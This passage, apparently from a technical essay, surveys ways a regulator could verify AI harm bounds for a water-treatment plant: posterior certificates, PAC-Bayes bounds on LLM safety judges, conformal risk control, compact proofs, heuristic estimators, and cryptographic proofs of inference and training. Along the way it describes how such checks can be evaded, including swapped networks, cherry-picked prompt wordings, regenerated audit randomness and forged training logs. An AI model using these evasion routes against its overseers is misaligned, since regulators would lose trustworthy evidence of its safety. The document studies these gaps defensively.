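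Lower bounds need more evidence than upper bounds, which are usually enough for a safety claim. For example, a closed plant that always stays closed never overdoses. But a developer could give that state any number, and the number would equal the average for the next state. If a check tested only for that equality, a claim that the probability of harm is *at least* 1 would pass.

These certificates contain at least one number per state. They are practical to store for four states or even many millions, but if each of 60 components can be working or faulty, a certificate would take up about nine exabytes. The certificates also assume that the probabilities in the table are known. If the developer is unsure which theory about the meter is right, it can certify a bound under each theory and average the bounds using the posterior probabilities. The averaged bound is still valid for every strategy,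 but the developer has to certify the posterior separately.

### Continuous unknowns

If a meter can be wrong by any percentage, rather than simply accurate or faulty, the sums in the posterior become integrals, which often have no exact formula. People usually write such models as *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices and give more weight to runs that match the data. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022), by Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, is about how to compute bounds that are certain to contain the posterior. Ordinary sampling can't provide such bounds.

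Dividing the unknown into intervals shows the basic idea. Suppose the meter reads between 0% and 40% too high, all values in that range are equally likely beforehand, and the tap samples become steadily less probable as the error grows.

| Meter error | Prior | Lowest probability of the samples | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10–20% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20–30% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
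| 30–40% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To find the highest possible posterior for an error above 30%, the developer takes the highest value in the last row and the lowest values in the others. This gives 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for the last row and 0.105 for the rest, so the posterior is at most 0.005/0.11, or about 4.5%. The opposite choices show the posterior is at least 1.2%. The table is a certificate because a regulator can check the limits for each interval and redo the arithmetic. Narrower intervals bring the upper and lower limits on the posterior closer together.

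"Universal" languages allow loops, so a program can make any number of random choices, and no finite table covers every possible run. If the runs outside the table have a total prior probability of 0.001, they can add at most 0.001 to either sum, which would raise the upper limit to about 5.4%.

The computation again grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Dividing the range of each of ten unknowns into four intervals gives about a million boxes, which a computer can check easily, but 30 unknowns give about 10¹⁸. Methods that exploit the structure of the program may need far fewer boxes, though the complexity argument is a reason to think that no method will always succeed.

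### Models that anyone can recompute

The developer can avoid the need for a certificate by choosing a model whose posteriors are easy to calculate. For example, if the drifting meter's error has 100 possible levels and each day's level depends only on the previous day's, updating the posterior takes about 10,000 multiplications a day, or 3.65 million for a whole year. An ordinary computer can do that in well under a second, so the regulator can run the calculation itself and compare its answer with the developer's.

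*Probabilistic circuits* extend this to more complicated models. A circuit is a graph of weighted sums and products, much like the graphs in CPOG. The parts of each product must involve different variables, and the branches of each sum must cover the same variables. A program can check both conditions in one pass through the graph. The regulator can then compute a posterior in two more passes, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, which takes about 20 million simple operations for a graph with ten million connections.

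When the developer compiles a circuit from another model, the regulator still needs proof that the two agree. No such proof is needed if the circuit is itself the model. Learning the circuit's weights from data does not make its posteriors harder to check. Rerunning the circuit confirms that a reported number is the posterior under the model in the file, whereas rerunning a learned estimator confirms only that the network produced that number.

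But some models have no circuit of manageable size. In Bryant and colleagues' tests, the largest graph would have needed about 2.8 billion clauses to describe, more than their program could number. A developer may therefore have to simplify the model of the plant, perhaps by leaving out the backflow that makes theory C dangerous. The regulator could then verify that the posterior was calculated exactly, even though it gives C no weight. Scientist AI's prior, by contrast, is meant to include C and every other theory that could be written as a program, which is too many to fit into a circuit.

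## Guarantees about a trained network's accuracy

A developer whose theories don't fit into a circuit may have to go back to a trained network, but it can still offer the regulator a guarantee about how often that network is wrong. PAC-Bayes bounds and conformal risk control provide this guarantee using labelled data, and compact proofs provide it by analyzing the network's weights. All three apply to the finished network, however it was trained. Heuristic estimators also analyze the weights, but they give a best guess instead of a guarantee.

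### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network tends to make fewer mistakes on the data it learned from than on new data. A *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits how much worse it can be on new data. The developer fixes a distribution P over possible networks before looking at the data, and picks a distribution Q over networks afterwards. With *n* independent samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every Q satisfies

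true error ≤ measured error + √[ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n* ]

The measured error is Q's average error rate on the samples, and the true error is its average error rate on new data from the same source. KL is the relative entropy, as before. If Q is a single network, KL(Q ‖ P) is −ln of the probability P assigns to that network. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a slightly simpler version of this bound to how often a language model makes things up.

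Researchers call P the "prior". It assigns probabilities to networks, whereas the prior over theories in Bayes' rule assigns them to explanations of the tap samples. P doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any P that the developer fixes in advance, and a bad choice only makes the bound weaker, but a bad prior over theories can make a harm bound wrong.

Suppose the developer has a million samples, the KL term is 10,000 nats and δ is 0.01. The bound then adds √(10,012/2,000,000), or about 0.071, to the measured error. That is far too much if the regulator wants to rule out an error rate above 0.001. A tighter version compares the measured and true error rates by their relative entropy, which helps when errors are rare. With a measured error of 0.001, it limits the true error to about 0.0135. Even with no measured errors, the limit is about 0.01, and lowering it to 0.001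 would require a KL term below about 990 nats.

Large networks usually have a much larger KL term. A network with a billion parameters, stored at two bits each, could have a KL term of about 1.4 billion nats. With a million samples, the first formula would then give an upper bound of 26 on the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes such uninformative bounds largely to the number of parameters.

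Researchers get around this by training only a tiny part of the network. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use the tighter version to certify judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They start from a public safety model, keep its parameters fixed and train a small adjustment. P assigns a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ to an adjustment that takes *b* bits to write down. For a model with eight billion parameters, the smallest adjustment takes 80 bits, the same as ten letters of text, and the KL term is only about 63 nats.

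These are their results for a judge with a billion parameters, at 95% confidence:

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certified limits for the five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. The bound adds very little, so most of the 22.6% comes from mistakes made by the judge with that limit. A more conventional adjustment took between 0.8 and 28 million bits and gave a limit of 100%.

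Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained similar guarantees for a model with four billion parameters that solves mathematics, programming, general-knowledge and database problems. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate it using only a tiny adjustment. This works because the bound depends only on the final network, not on the size of the search that found it. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

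An outside party can recompute these bounds if it has the original model, the adjustment and the labelled samples. It counts the bits, reruns the network and puts the results into the formula. The bound applies only to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for a version of LLaMA 2 with two-bit parameters may not hold for the original LLaMA 2.

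Some of the assumptions are harder to check. If the original model was trained on the samples, P would depend on them and the bound would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware that this happened. New cases must also come from the same source as the samples, so the developer has to recompute the bound after changing the model being judged, its system prompt or the mix of prompts.

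A regulator who can collect fresh data may not need PAC-Bayes. If a fixed network makes no errors on a million new samples, its error rate is below about five in a million with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes mainly helps a developer who has too little labelled data to set some aside. Even then, its advantage is limited. On the two smallest benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues got tighter bounds from ordinary testing once they held back about 10% of the data.

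Both methods bound only the network's average error rate. If one question in 2,000 is about a possible overdose, a network with an error rate of one in 1,000 could get all of those questions wrong.

### Conformal risk control

The regulator may care more about which actions the guardrail allows than about the network's errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to choose the guardrail's threshold so that the average loss stays below a target α.

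Let the loss for a night be 1 if the guardrail would allow a harmful action and 0 otherwise. A lower threshold blocks more actions, so it never increases this loss. The developer takes *n* past nights for which it knows whether the proposed action was harmful, and picks the highest threshold *t* that satisfies

(L₁(*t*) + … + Lₙ(*t*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next night is then at most α. If α is 0.001 and there are 9,999 past nights, the developer can choose a threshold that would have let through up to nine harmful actions on those nights. With fewer than 999 past nights, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the guardrail has to block everything.

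The guarantee assumes that the nights are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the past nights and the next one is equally probable. If the developer could also see the next night's outcome, it could choose a threshold with an average loss of at most α over all *n* + 1 nights. Because the nights are exchangeable, the next night's expected loss would then also be at most α. The real developer can't see that outcome, so it counts it as harmful, which adds the extra 1 in the formula and makes its threshold at least as cautious.

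This works for any network, even one that outputs random numbers, because the threshold compensates for bad estimates by blocking more actions. The regulator could recompute the threshold in a spreadsheet from a table of the network's estimate and the actual outcome for each night. It would still have to trust that the developer hadn't left out any bad nights.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over both the past data and the next case, so an unlucky set of past nights can produce a threshold that is too lenient. For example, a threshold with a real risk of 0.003 has a 5% chance of letting through no harmful actions in 999 nights, and the developer would then accept it for a target of 0.001.

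The guarantee is also an average over nights, so a guardrail can meet its target and still be dangerous whenever the intake freezes. If the intake freezes on 1% of nights and the guardrail allows a harmful action on a tenth of those, the overall rate is 0.001, which meets the target.

Data from a real plant would probably violate exchangeability too, since the seasons change and an agent can learn which actions the guardrail allows. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a variant of the method for practical data that may not be exchangeable.

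Blocking an action can also cause harm, for example when the water already has too little chlorine. A lower threshold might then increase the loss, so the original proof no longer works. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the essential requirement is *stability*, meaning roughly that one more data point barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that when the developer chooses among *m* thresholds, the risk can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(ln *m*/*n*). For 100 thresholds and 10,000 nights, this is about 0.02, or 20 times the target of 0.001.

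### Compact proofs

For a small enough network, the developer can prove a limit on the error rate without collecting any data. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can run such a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs to find its exact accuracy, but a fifth number would multiply the inputs by 64.

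Writing a shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that their transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The proof assumes the worst possible behavior for any part of the network that this explanation doesn't cover.

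One of their proofs needs only inputs with at most three different numbers. The structure of these transformers ensures that if the network is right on a certain set of these simpler inputs, it is also right on a related input with four different numbers. Other proofs replace parts of the network with cruder approximations. The table gives average results over the 151 networks:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
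|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| One of the crudest approximations | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Checking the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and guarantees almost as much accuracy. Reducing the computation further makes the guarantee considerably weaker.

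Each proof has two parts. A general theorem shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, and a record of the program's run gives the result for one network. The regulator can check the theorem once and then rerun the program on the developer's weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general design as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The regulator doesn't have to trust the explanation, because a wrong one weakens the guarantee without making it false.

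The percentages are averages over all inputs, but the proofs work by showing that the network is right on particular inputs, so a regulator could look up whether a specific input is among them. The network may be right or wrong on inputs the proof doesn't cover.

The method has since worked on a few other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how ReLU units add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine the elements of mathematical groups and gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations allowed.

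Accuracy guarantees are much harder to prove for larger networks because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Such errors often cancel, but there may be no short proof that they do.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for language models with up to three billion parameters, but they establish much less than a guarantee of accuracy. The method copies each block of the model into a simpler program and records how far the copy's outputs differ from the original's. Anyone can rerun the comparison. In the experiments, however, the copies use the original weights, so any differences come only from how the two programs do the arithmetic. The measurements also cover only selected prompts, and one GPT-2 test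 used just two. A Lean theorem extends the limits on each block's differences to the whole model, but only if those limits hold for every possible input, which the measurements can't establish.

### Estimating rare outputs without sampling them

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has been developing this idea since Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed the *heuristic estimator* in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator is a program that estimates a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. Its basic rule is to treat two things as independent unless an argument shows otherwise.

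The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how breaking a rare event into its conditions could make its probability easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

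The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an overdose at the plant requires three devices to fail on the same night, and each fails on one night in a million. If the failures are independent, the estimated probability is 10⁻¹⁸. But if a power cut disables all three on one night in ten million, the real probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. Someone who notices the shared power supply can add it to the argument and correct the estimate. Until then, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk.

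Researchers haven't settled exactly what a heuristic estimator should do. Christiano and colleagues listed desirable properties that no existing estimator had. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

The Center's more recent goal is to match or beat random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that this is possible for every type of network, given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. The estimator must work from that structure, without relying on unseen inputs behaving like those already tested. By 2025 the Center had methods for several simple mathematical problems, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

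*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for simple layered networks with random weights. The method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and calculates the corresponding summary for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which are also the hardest to find by testing.

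The method has been proven accurate on average over random weights, but its estimate for a particular network could be far off, and a trained network's weights aren't random. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center to improve the method, says the method also breaks down as networks get deeper. In an earlier project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team found that methods using a language model's internals could beat naive sampling, but it then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

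If an outside party has the weights, it can rerun such an estimator and get the same number. For a trained network, it would also need the explanation, which could be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to verify this explanation. The Center expects another program to build the explanation while watching the network train, and its accuracy guarantee would hold on average over the randomness of training. Requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the allowed computation by the size of the network, which the Center doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

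The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that someone could in principle scramble a network so thoroughly that its weights revealed nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This would be a serious problem for a regulator who sees only the finished network, and it is one reason the Center wants to monitor training. The same post says the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. The Center's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

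### Accurate answers that disagree with the posterior

None of these methods compares a learned estimator with the posterior. Those based on data compare its answers with what happened, and a network can do well on that comparison for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule.

In the earlier example, a coin is fair, but the two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the posterior gives the next toss a probability of heads of about 0.597. A network that answers 0.5 is wrong about the posterior but more accurate about the coin, with an expected Brier score of 0.250 instead of 0.259, because neither theory is true.

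The opposite case is more dangerous for the plant. Suppose the posterior gives a 2% probability to the earlier theory that any dose above 5 is certain to cause disaster, and the plant has never tried a dose that high. Under every other theory, a dose of 5.1 causes harm with probability 0.001, so the posterior probability of harm at that dose is about 0.021. A network that left out the disaster theory would output 0.001. Its outputs for doses up to 5 could still match the posterior perfectly, so a PAC-Bayes bound or a conformal threshold based on those doses would be the same whether or not the network accounted for the disaster theory.

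Small errors are hard to detect even when the data cover the right doses. Lamb and colleagues also certify an upper limit on the network's Brier score, but estimates that are typically 0.005 away from the true probabilities raise the score by only 0.005², or 0.000025. With a million samples, a KL term of 63 nats and a measured score of 0.0086, the certified limit at 99% confidence would be about 0.0012 above the measured score, nearly 50 times the increase from those errors. To detect such errors, the regulator would also need to know the best possible score, which depends on the true probabilities.

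A compact proof could in principle measure the network's accuracy against the correct posterior instead of against outcomes. Gross and colleagues could score their transformers because the largest of four numbers is easy to compute. Here, the developer would need to compute the correct posterior for every input the proof covers, which is feasible only for a limited list of theories. The same limit applies to a neural network verifier.

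## Cryptographic proof that a computation was run as stated

A guarantee about a trained network applies only to that network. The regulator may have tested a learned estimator for months, but on the night the chlorine dose goes up, the regulator receives only a number, 0.0087, from a computer it doesn't control. The developer could have switched to a network that costs less to run or typed in the number by hand.

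A *proof of inference* rules this out by showing that a particular network produced a particular output from a particular input. A *proof of training* shows that a network's weights came from a stated training procedure on particular data. Interest in these proofs grew in November 2026, when Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs of inference for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the response.

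### How a proof of inference works

The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that fixes them without disclosing them. It usually computes this string with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. For a large network, the developer hashes small blocks of data, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show that one block out of a million belongs to the commitment, the developer needs to reveal only that block and 20 hashes.

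The next step is to turn the computation into arithmetic constraints. Suppose one ReLU unit in the estimator has inputs 4 and 1 and secret weights 3 and −2. The developer records the intermediate values u = 12, v = −2 and b = 10 and the output f = 10, and has to show that they satisfy:

- u = w₁ × 4 and v = w₂ × 1
- b = u + v
- f × (f − b) = 0, with f ≥ 0 and f − b ≥ 0

The last line forces f to be the larger of 0 and b, which is the ReLU rule. The developer proves the inequalities by showing that f and f − b both appear in a public table of permitted values.

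Both parties calculate with remainders modulo a prime, as in the sum-check protocol, and a careless design would let the developer exploit this. If the prime were 101, the developer could claim that 3 × 40 is 19, because 120 leaves a remainder of 19. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits every intermediate value so that no calculation can wrap around in this way.

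A real network has too many constraints to check individually. Solberg's system commits to about 600 billion values for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). Sum-check reduces the constraints to claims about a few random points. An error-correcting code then makes spot checks reliable. The developer treats each table of values as a polynomial and doubles the table's length by calculating extra points on the polynomial. Two tables that originally differed in a single entry now differ in more than half of their entries, so a few hundred random checks would almost certainly reveal a substituted table.

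In the earlier sum-check example, the regulator chose the random numbers, so nobody else had reason to trust the exchange. Here the developer calculates them by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't know the next number until it has fixed its message, and anyone can repeat the hashing later. The proof is then a file that a customer or another regulator can also check. They need the commitment, the input and the output to check it, but not the weights.

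A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. To show that a proof has this property, cryptographers write a program that has only the public statement but can produce transcripts that look like real ones. The program can do this because it picks the random questions in advance, which a real developer can't. Since the program never had the model's weights, a transcript can't reveal anything about them.

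A short proof isn't necessarily zero-knowledge. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret network, so the system is meant for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights.

### What proofs of inference cost

These proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed a newer system, DeepProve. The table compares these results with Solberg's and with those for a method in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) that proves only part of the computation. The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly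 comparable.

| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | Whole model | 388 s | 2.4 s | 0.18 MB |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Whole model, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | 5.1 s | 18 MB |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s | 46 s | 4.6 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | Whole model, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 141 MB |

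Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the one in the table costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is a lot for a busy chatbot but very little for a system that makes one dosing decision a night.

FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 16 billion for any one token. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on a single GPU, and each proof is about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof checks only one token of the response. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times the computing resources of having the model read the same text.

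Lim and Yong reduce the work of proving by sampling. The developer commits to the values that pass between the 163 parts of the model, then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If one of the 161 parts in between is wrong, the regulator has only a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, because the method doesn't use an error-correcting code to spread the error. Raising the chance to 95% would take 160 separate audits. A developer that generates its own random numbers could also fake some values, check which parts it would have to prove, and try again until the selection missed the fakes. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Someone else therefore has to supply the random numbers after the developer has committed to the values.

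### Integer copies of a network

Most of these proofs are about a copy of the network that uses integer arithmetic, because floating-point results can depend on the order of operations. The copy can behave differently from the original. In Solberg's tests, the copy's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong found about 85% agreement for their copy. A regulator should therefore test the integer copy and require the developer to use it at the plant.

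Song avoids the copy by committing to the values the floating-point network produced and checking random samples of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. This is a good way to detect whether a provider has been serving a cheaper model. But with the default settings, just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens can be wrong without any risk of rejection. A developer could run the right network and then change the few tokens that spell out 0.0087. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's goals.

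The software that checks a proof of inference is part of the trusted base, just as a kernel is. Solberg says that FlashProve's protocol has a correctness proof in Lean, but that its programs have only been tested.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because every step runs the network forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. A proof has to cover all of this, often for many thousands of steps.

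*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports performance figures for earlier systems. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof is only 1.6 MB and takes 0.13 seconds to check, but proving 10,000 steps at that rate would take 102 days. ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a network with 3.5 million parameters. With ZKAudit, a model developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and can later prove the answers to an auditor's questions about either one (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

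Some systems are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL proves an update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second on a GPU. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) trains only a small adjustment to an existing language model. Each step takes about 17 seconds to prove, or roughly 47 hours for 10,000 steps. The final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 0.18 seconds to check. None of these results comes close to covering the full training of a large language model.

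Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished network performs, without proving how it was trained. The auditor decides how to score the network, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test data, so the developer can't tailor the network to the test. The developer proves the score without revealing the weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of test data, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds and checking takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete system might be slower.

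I think this is more useful to the plant's regulator than a proof of training. It could let the regulator score an estimator on simulated plants with known faults, even if the developer refuses to release the weights. Liang and colleagues warn that such a proof is evidence about one stated property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

### Rerunning the computation

If the regulator has the weights and the input, it can run the network itself, but it is hard to decide whether two slightly different answers count as a match. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that chip makers don't fully specify how their specialized hardware does arithmetic, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce the rounding in an honest result. The answer can also change on the same machine, depending on how many other requests the server is processing.

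Even a tiny difference could remove theory C from the plausible set and reduce the bound on harm, even if nobody cheated. If the regulator accepts small differences, the developer can choose whichever nearby value gives the smaller bound.

One solution is to make the computation repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler settings always produce exactly the same output scores, and presents a system designed to meet this definition. Repeatability can slow inference. Song reports a 58–98% slowdown on a single GPU from the library of repeatable operations in another system, Verde.

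TOPLOC, which Song also describes, allows for small differences. It stores 258 bytes of intermediate results for every 32 tokens, and an auditor who has the weights can recompute them and check whether the two sets are close enough. A developer could also use a chip that signs a statement of which program it ran. This slows a busy server by only about 3%, but the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

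For training, the equivalent of a rerun is a *proof-of-learning log*. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and random seeds used in between. An outside party picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved set of weights, and checks that the result is close to the next. Rounding differences can grow over an interval, so the check has to accept fairly large differences, which gives a dishonest developer more room to forge the log. If the outside party repeats 10 intervals out of 1,000, it has a 99% chance of missing a single forged one. Repeating all of them takes as much computation as the original training, and the outside party needs to see the weights and data either way.

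### Checking a refutation without seeing it

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide a SAT solver's certificate. A company might want this because the steps of a refutation can reveal how its solver works. The protocol that Karthikeyan and colleagues improved in 2026 hides the refutation but leaves the formula public, so it would not hide a description of the water plant's valves and pumps.

The developer turns each clause into a polynomial whose roots represent the clause's parts, and commits to the polynomial's coefficients. For every step of the refutation, the developer and regulator check an equation between the hidden polynomials that holds only if the new clause follows from the earlier ones. Finally, they check that the last clause is empty. The regulator learns that the formula is unsatisfiable, how many steps the refutation has, and the size of its largest clause, but not which clauses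 the developer combined.

An earlier version of the protocol, ZKUNSAT, could combine only two clauses per step. Solvers often combine many, so the developer had to split the solver's steps and commit to every intermediate clause, which used a lot of memory. Allowing steps of any length would reveal their lengths. Karthikeyan and colleagues give every step the same length by repeating clauses to fill out short steps and dividing long ones. With 16 combinations per step and 32 GB of memory, they certified 357 of 510 refutations, compared with 220 for the earlier version.

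The formulas came from a 2002 competition, and newer ones usually have much larger refutations. The protocol is also interactive, so it doesn't leave a file that others can check.

### A valid proof of a wrong posterior

Suppose the developer's network gives posteriors of 0.905 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.005 for C, a small error that drops C from the plausible set. The developer commits to this network, runs it on the plant's tap samples and proves that these three numbers are its output. The regulator's checker accepts the proof, as it would accept a proof of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 from a more accurate network, because the constraints describe the multiplications, additions and table lookups inside the network and none of them requires the output to follow Bayes' rule.

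The developer can no longer replace the network after the regulator has tested it, or change 0.005 to another number. This makes the regulator's earlier tests much more valuable, provided the tested network has the same commitment as the one in the proof. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof ties the output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model.

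A proof of training wouldn't reveal the error either. Training can end with a loss of zero despite the omission, as with the GFlowNet that never generated C, and the developer could prove that this training took place exactly as stated. The proof wouldn't show whether the prior was reasonable, whether the training was good enough, or whether the developer had removed alarming tap samples before committing to the data.

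The developer can also choose which results it submits. It could run a language-based estimator on 20 wordings of the same question, then send the regulator only the lowest probability of harm, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix the wording in advance and get the tap samples from a source the developer doesn't control.

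## What a certificate for a posterior-based harm bound would contain

The water plant's regulator may want proof that a harm bound of 0.02 is correct, not only that a network ran as stated. If the theories are simple enough, the definition of the plausible set shows what that proof must contain.

### What the developer has to prove

The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the plausible set assigns. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Each posterior is a score (prior times likelihood) divided by the same constant, the evidence. The test therefore gives the same result with scores in place of posteriors, and nobody has to compute the evidence.

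Suppose the developer lists some high-scoring theories, with a total score of W. If an unlisted theory scores lower than every theory on the list, they all rank above it. If its score is also below αW, it is too improbable to be in the plausible set. So an unlisted theory can be in the set only if its score is at least

cutoff = the smaller of αW and the lowest score on the list

To prove that the bound is at most *b*, the developer therefore has to show two things:

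- Every listed theory gives harm a probability of at most *b*.
- No unlisted theory has both a score at or above the cutoff and a probability of harm above *b*.

The claim about unlisted theories is that no counterexample exists. An "unsatisfiable" answer from a SAT solver is the same kind of claim, so a solver might be able to prove this one and produce a proof file.

| Contents of the certificate | What the checker does |
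|---|---|
| The listed theories | Calculates each score from the published prior and data, makes sure no theory appears twice, and works out the cutoff |
| A limit on harm for each listed theory | Verifies the limit and compares it with *b* |
| A proof about the unlisted theories | Writes the formula itself from the model and the cutoff, then checks that the proof refutes that formula |

This would be level 9 on the scale Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers, while a network whose estimate converges only with more computing power would be level 6.

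### The three theories about the flow meter

In the example with three theories, A, B and C have scores of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and give harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6. Suppose the developer lists only A.

If α is 0.05, the cutoff is 0.05 × 0.09, or 0.0045. B is above it and C is below it. The developer can prove a bound of 0.02 but nothing lower, because B would then be a counterexample. If α is 0.01, the cutoff is 0.0009. C is now just above it, so the lowest bound the developer can prove is 0.6. Both results match the bounds from the full posterior. (Dividing by the evidence, 0.1, would turn the two cutoffs into posteriors of 0.045 and 0.009, but the checker doesn't need them.)

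A short list can make the provable bound higher than necessary. If α is 0.0105, C is just outside the plausible set and the exact bound is 0.02. With only A on the list, the cutoff is 0.000945, so C still counts as a counterexample. Adding B raises the cutoff to about 0.00104, which excludes C and lets the developer prove the 0.02 bound.

The checker has to look for duplicates because they would inflate W. With α at 0.01, listing A twice would raise the cutoff to 0.0018. C would fall below it, and the developer could appear to prove a bound of 0.02 when the correct bound is 0.6.

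### Using an untrusted network to write the list

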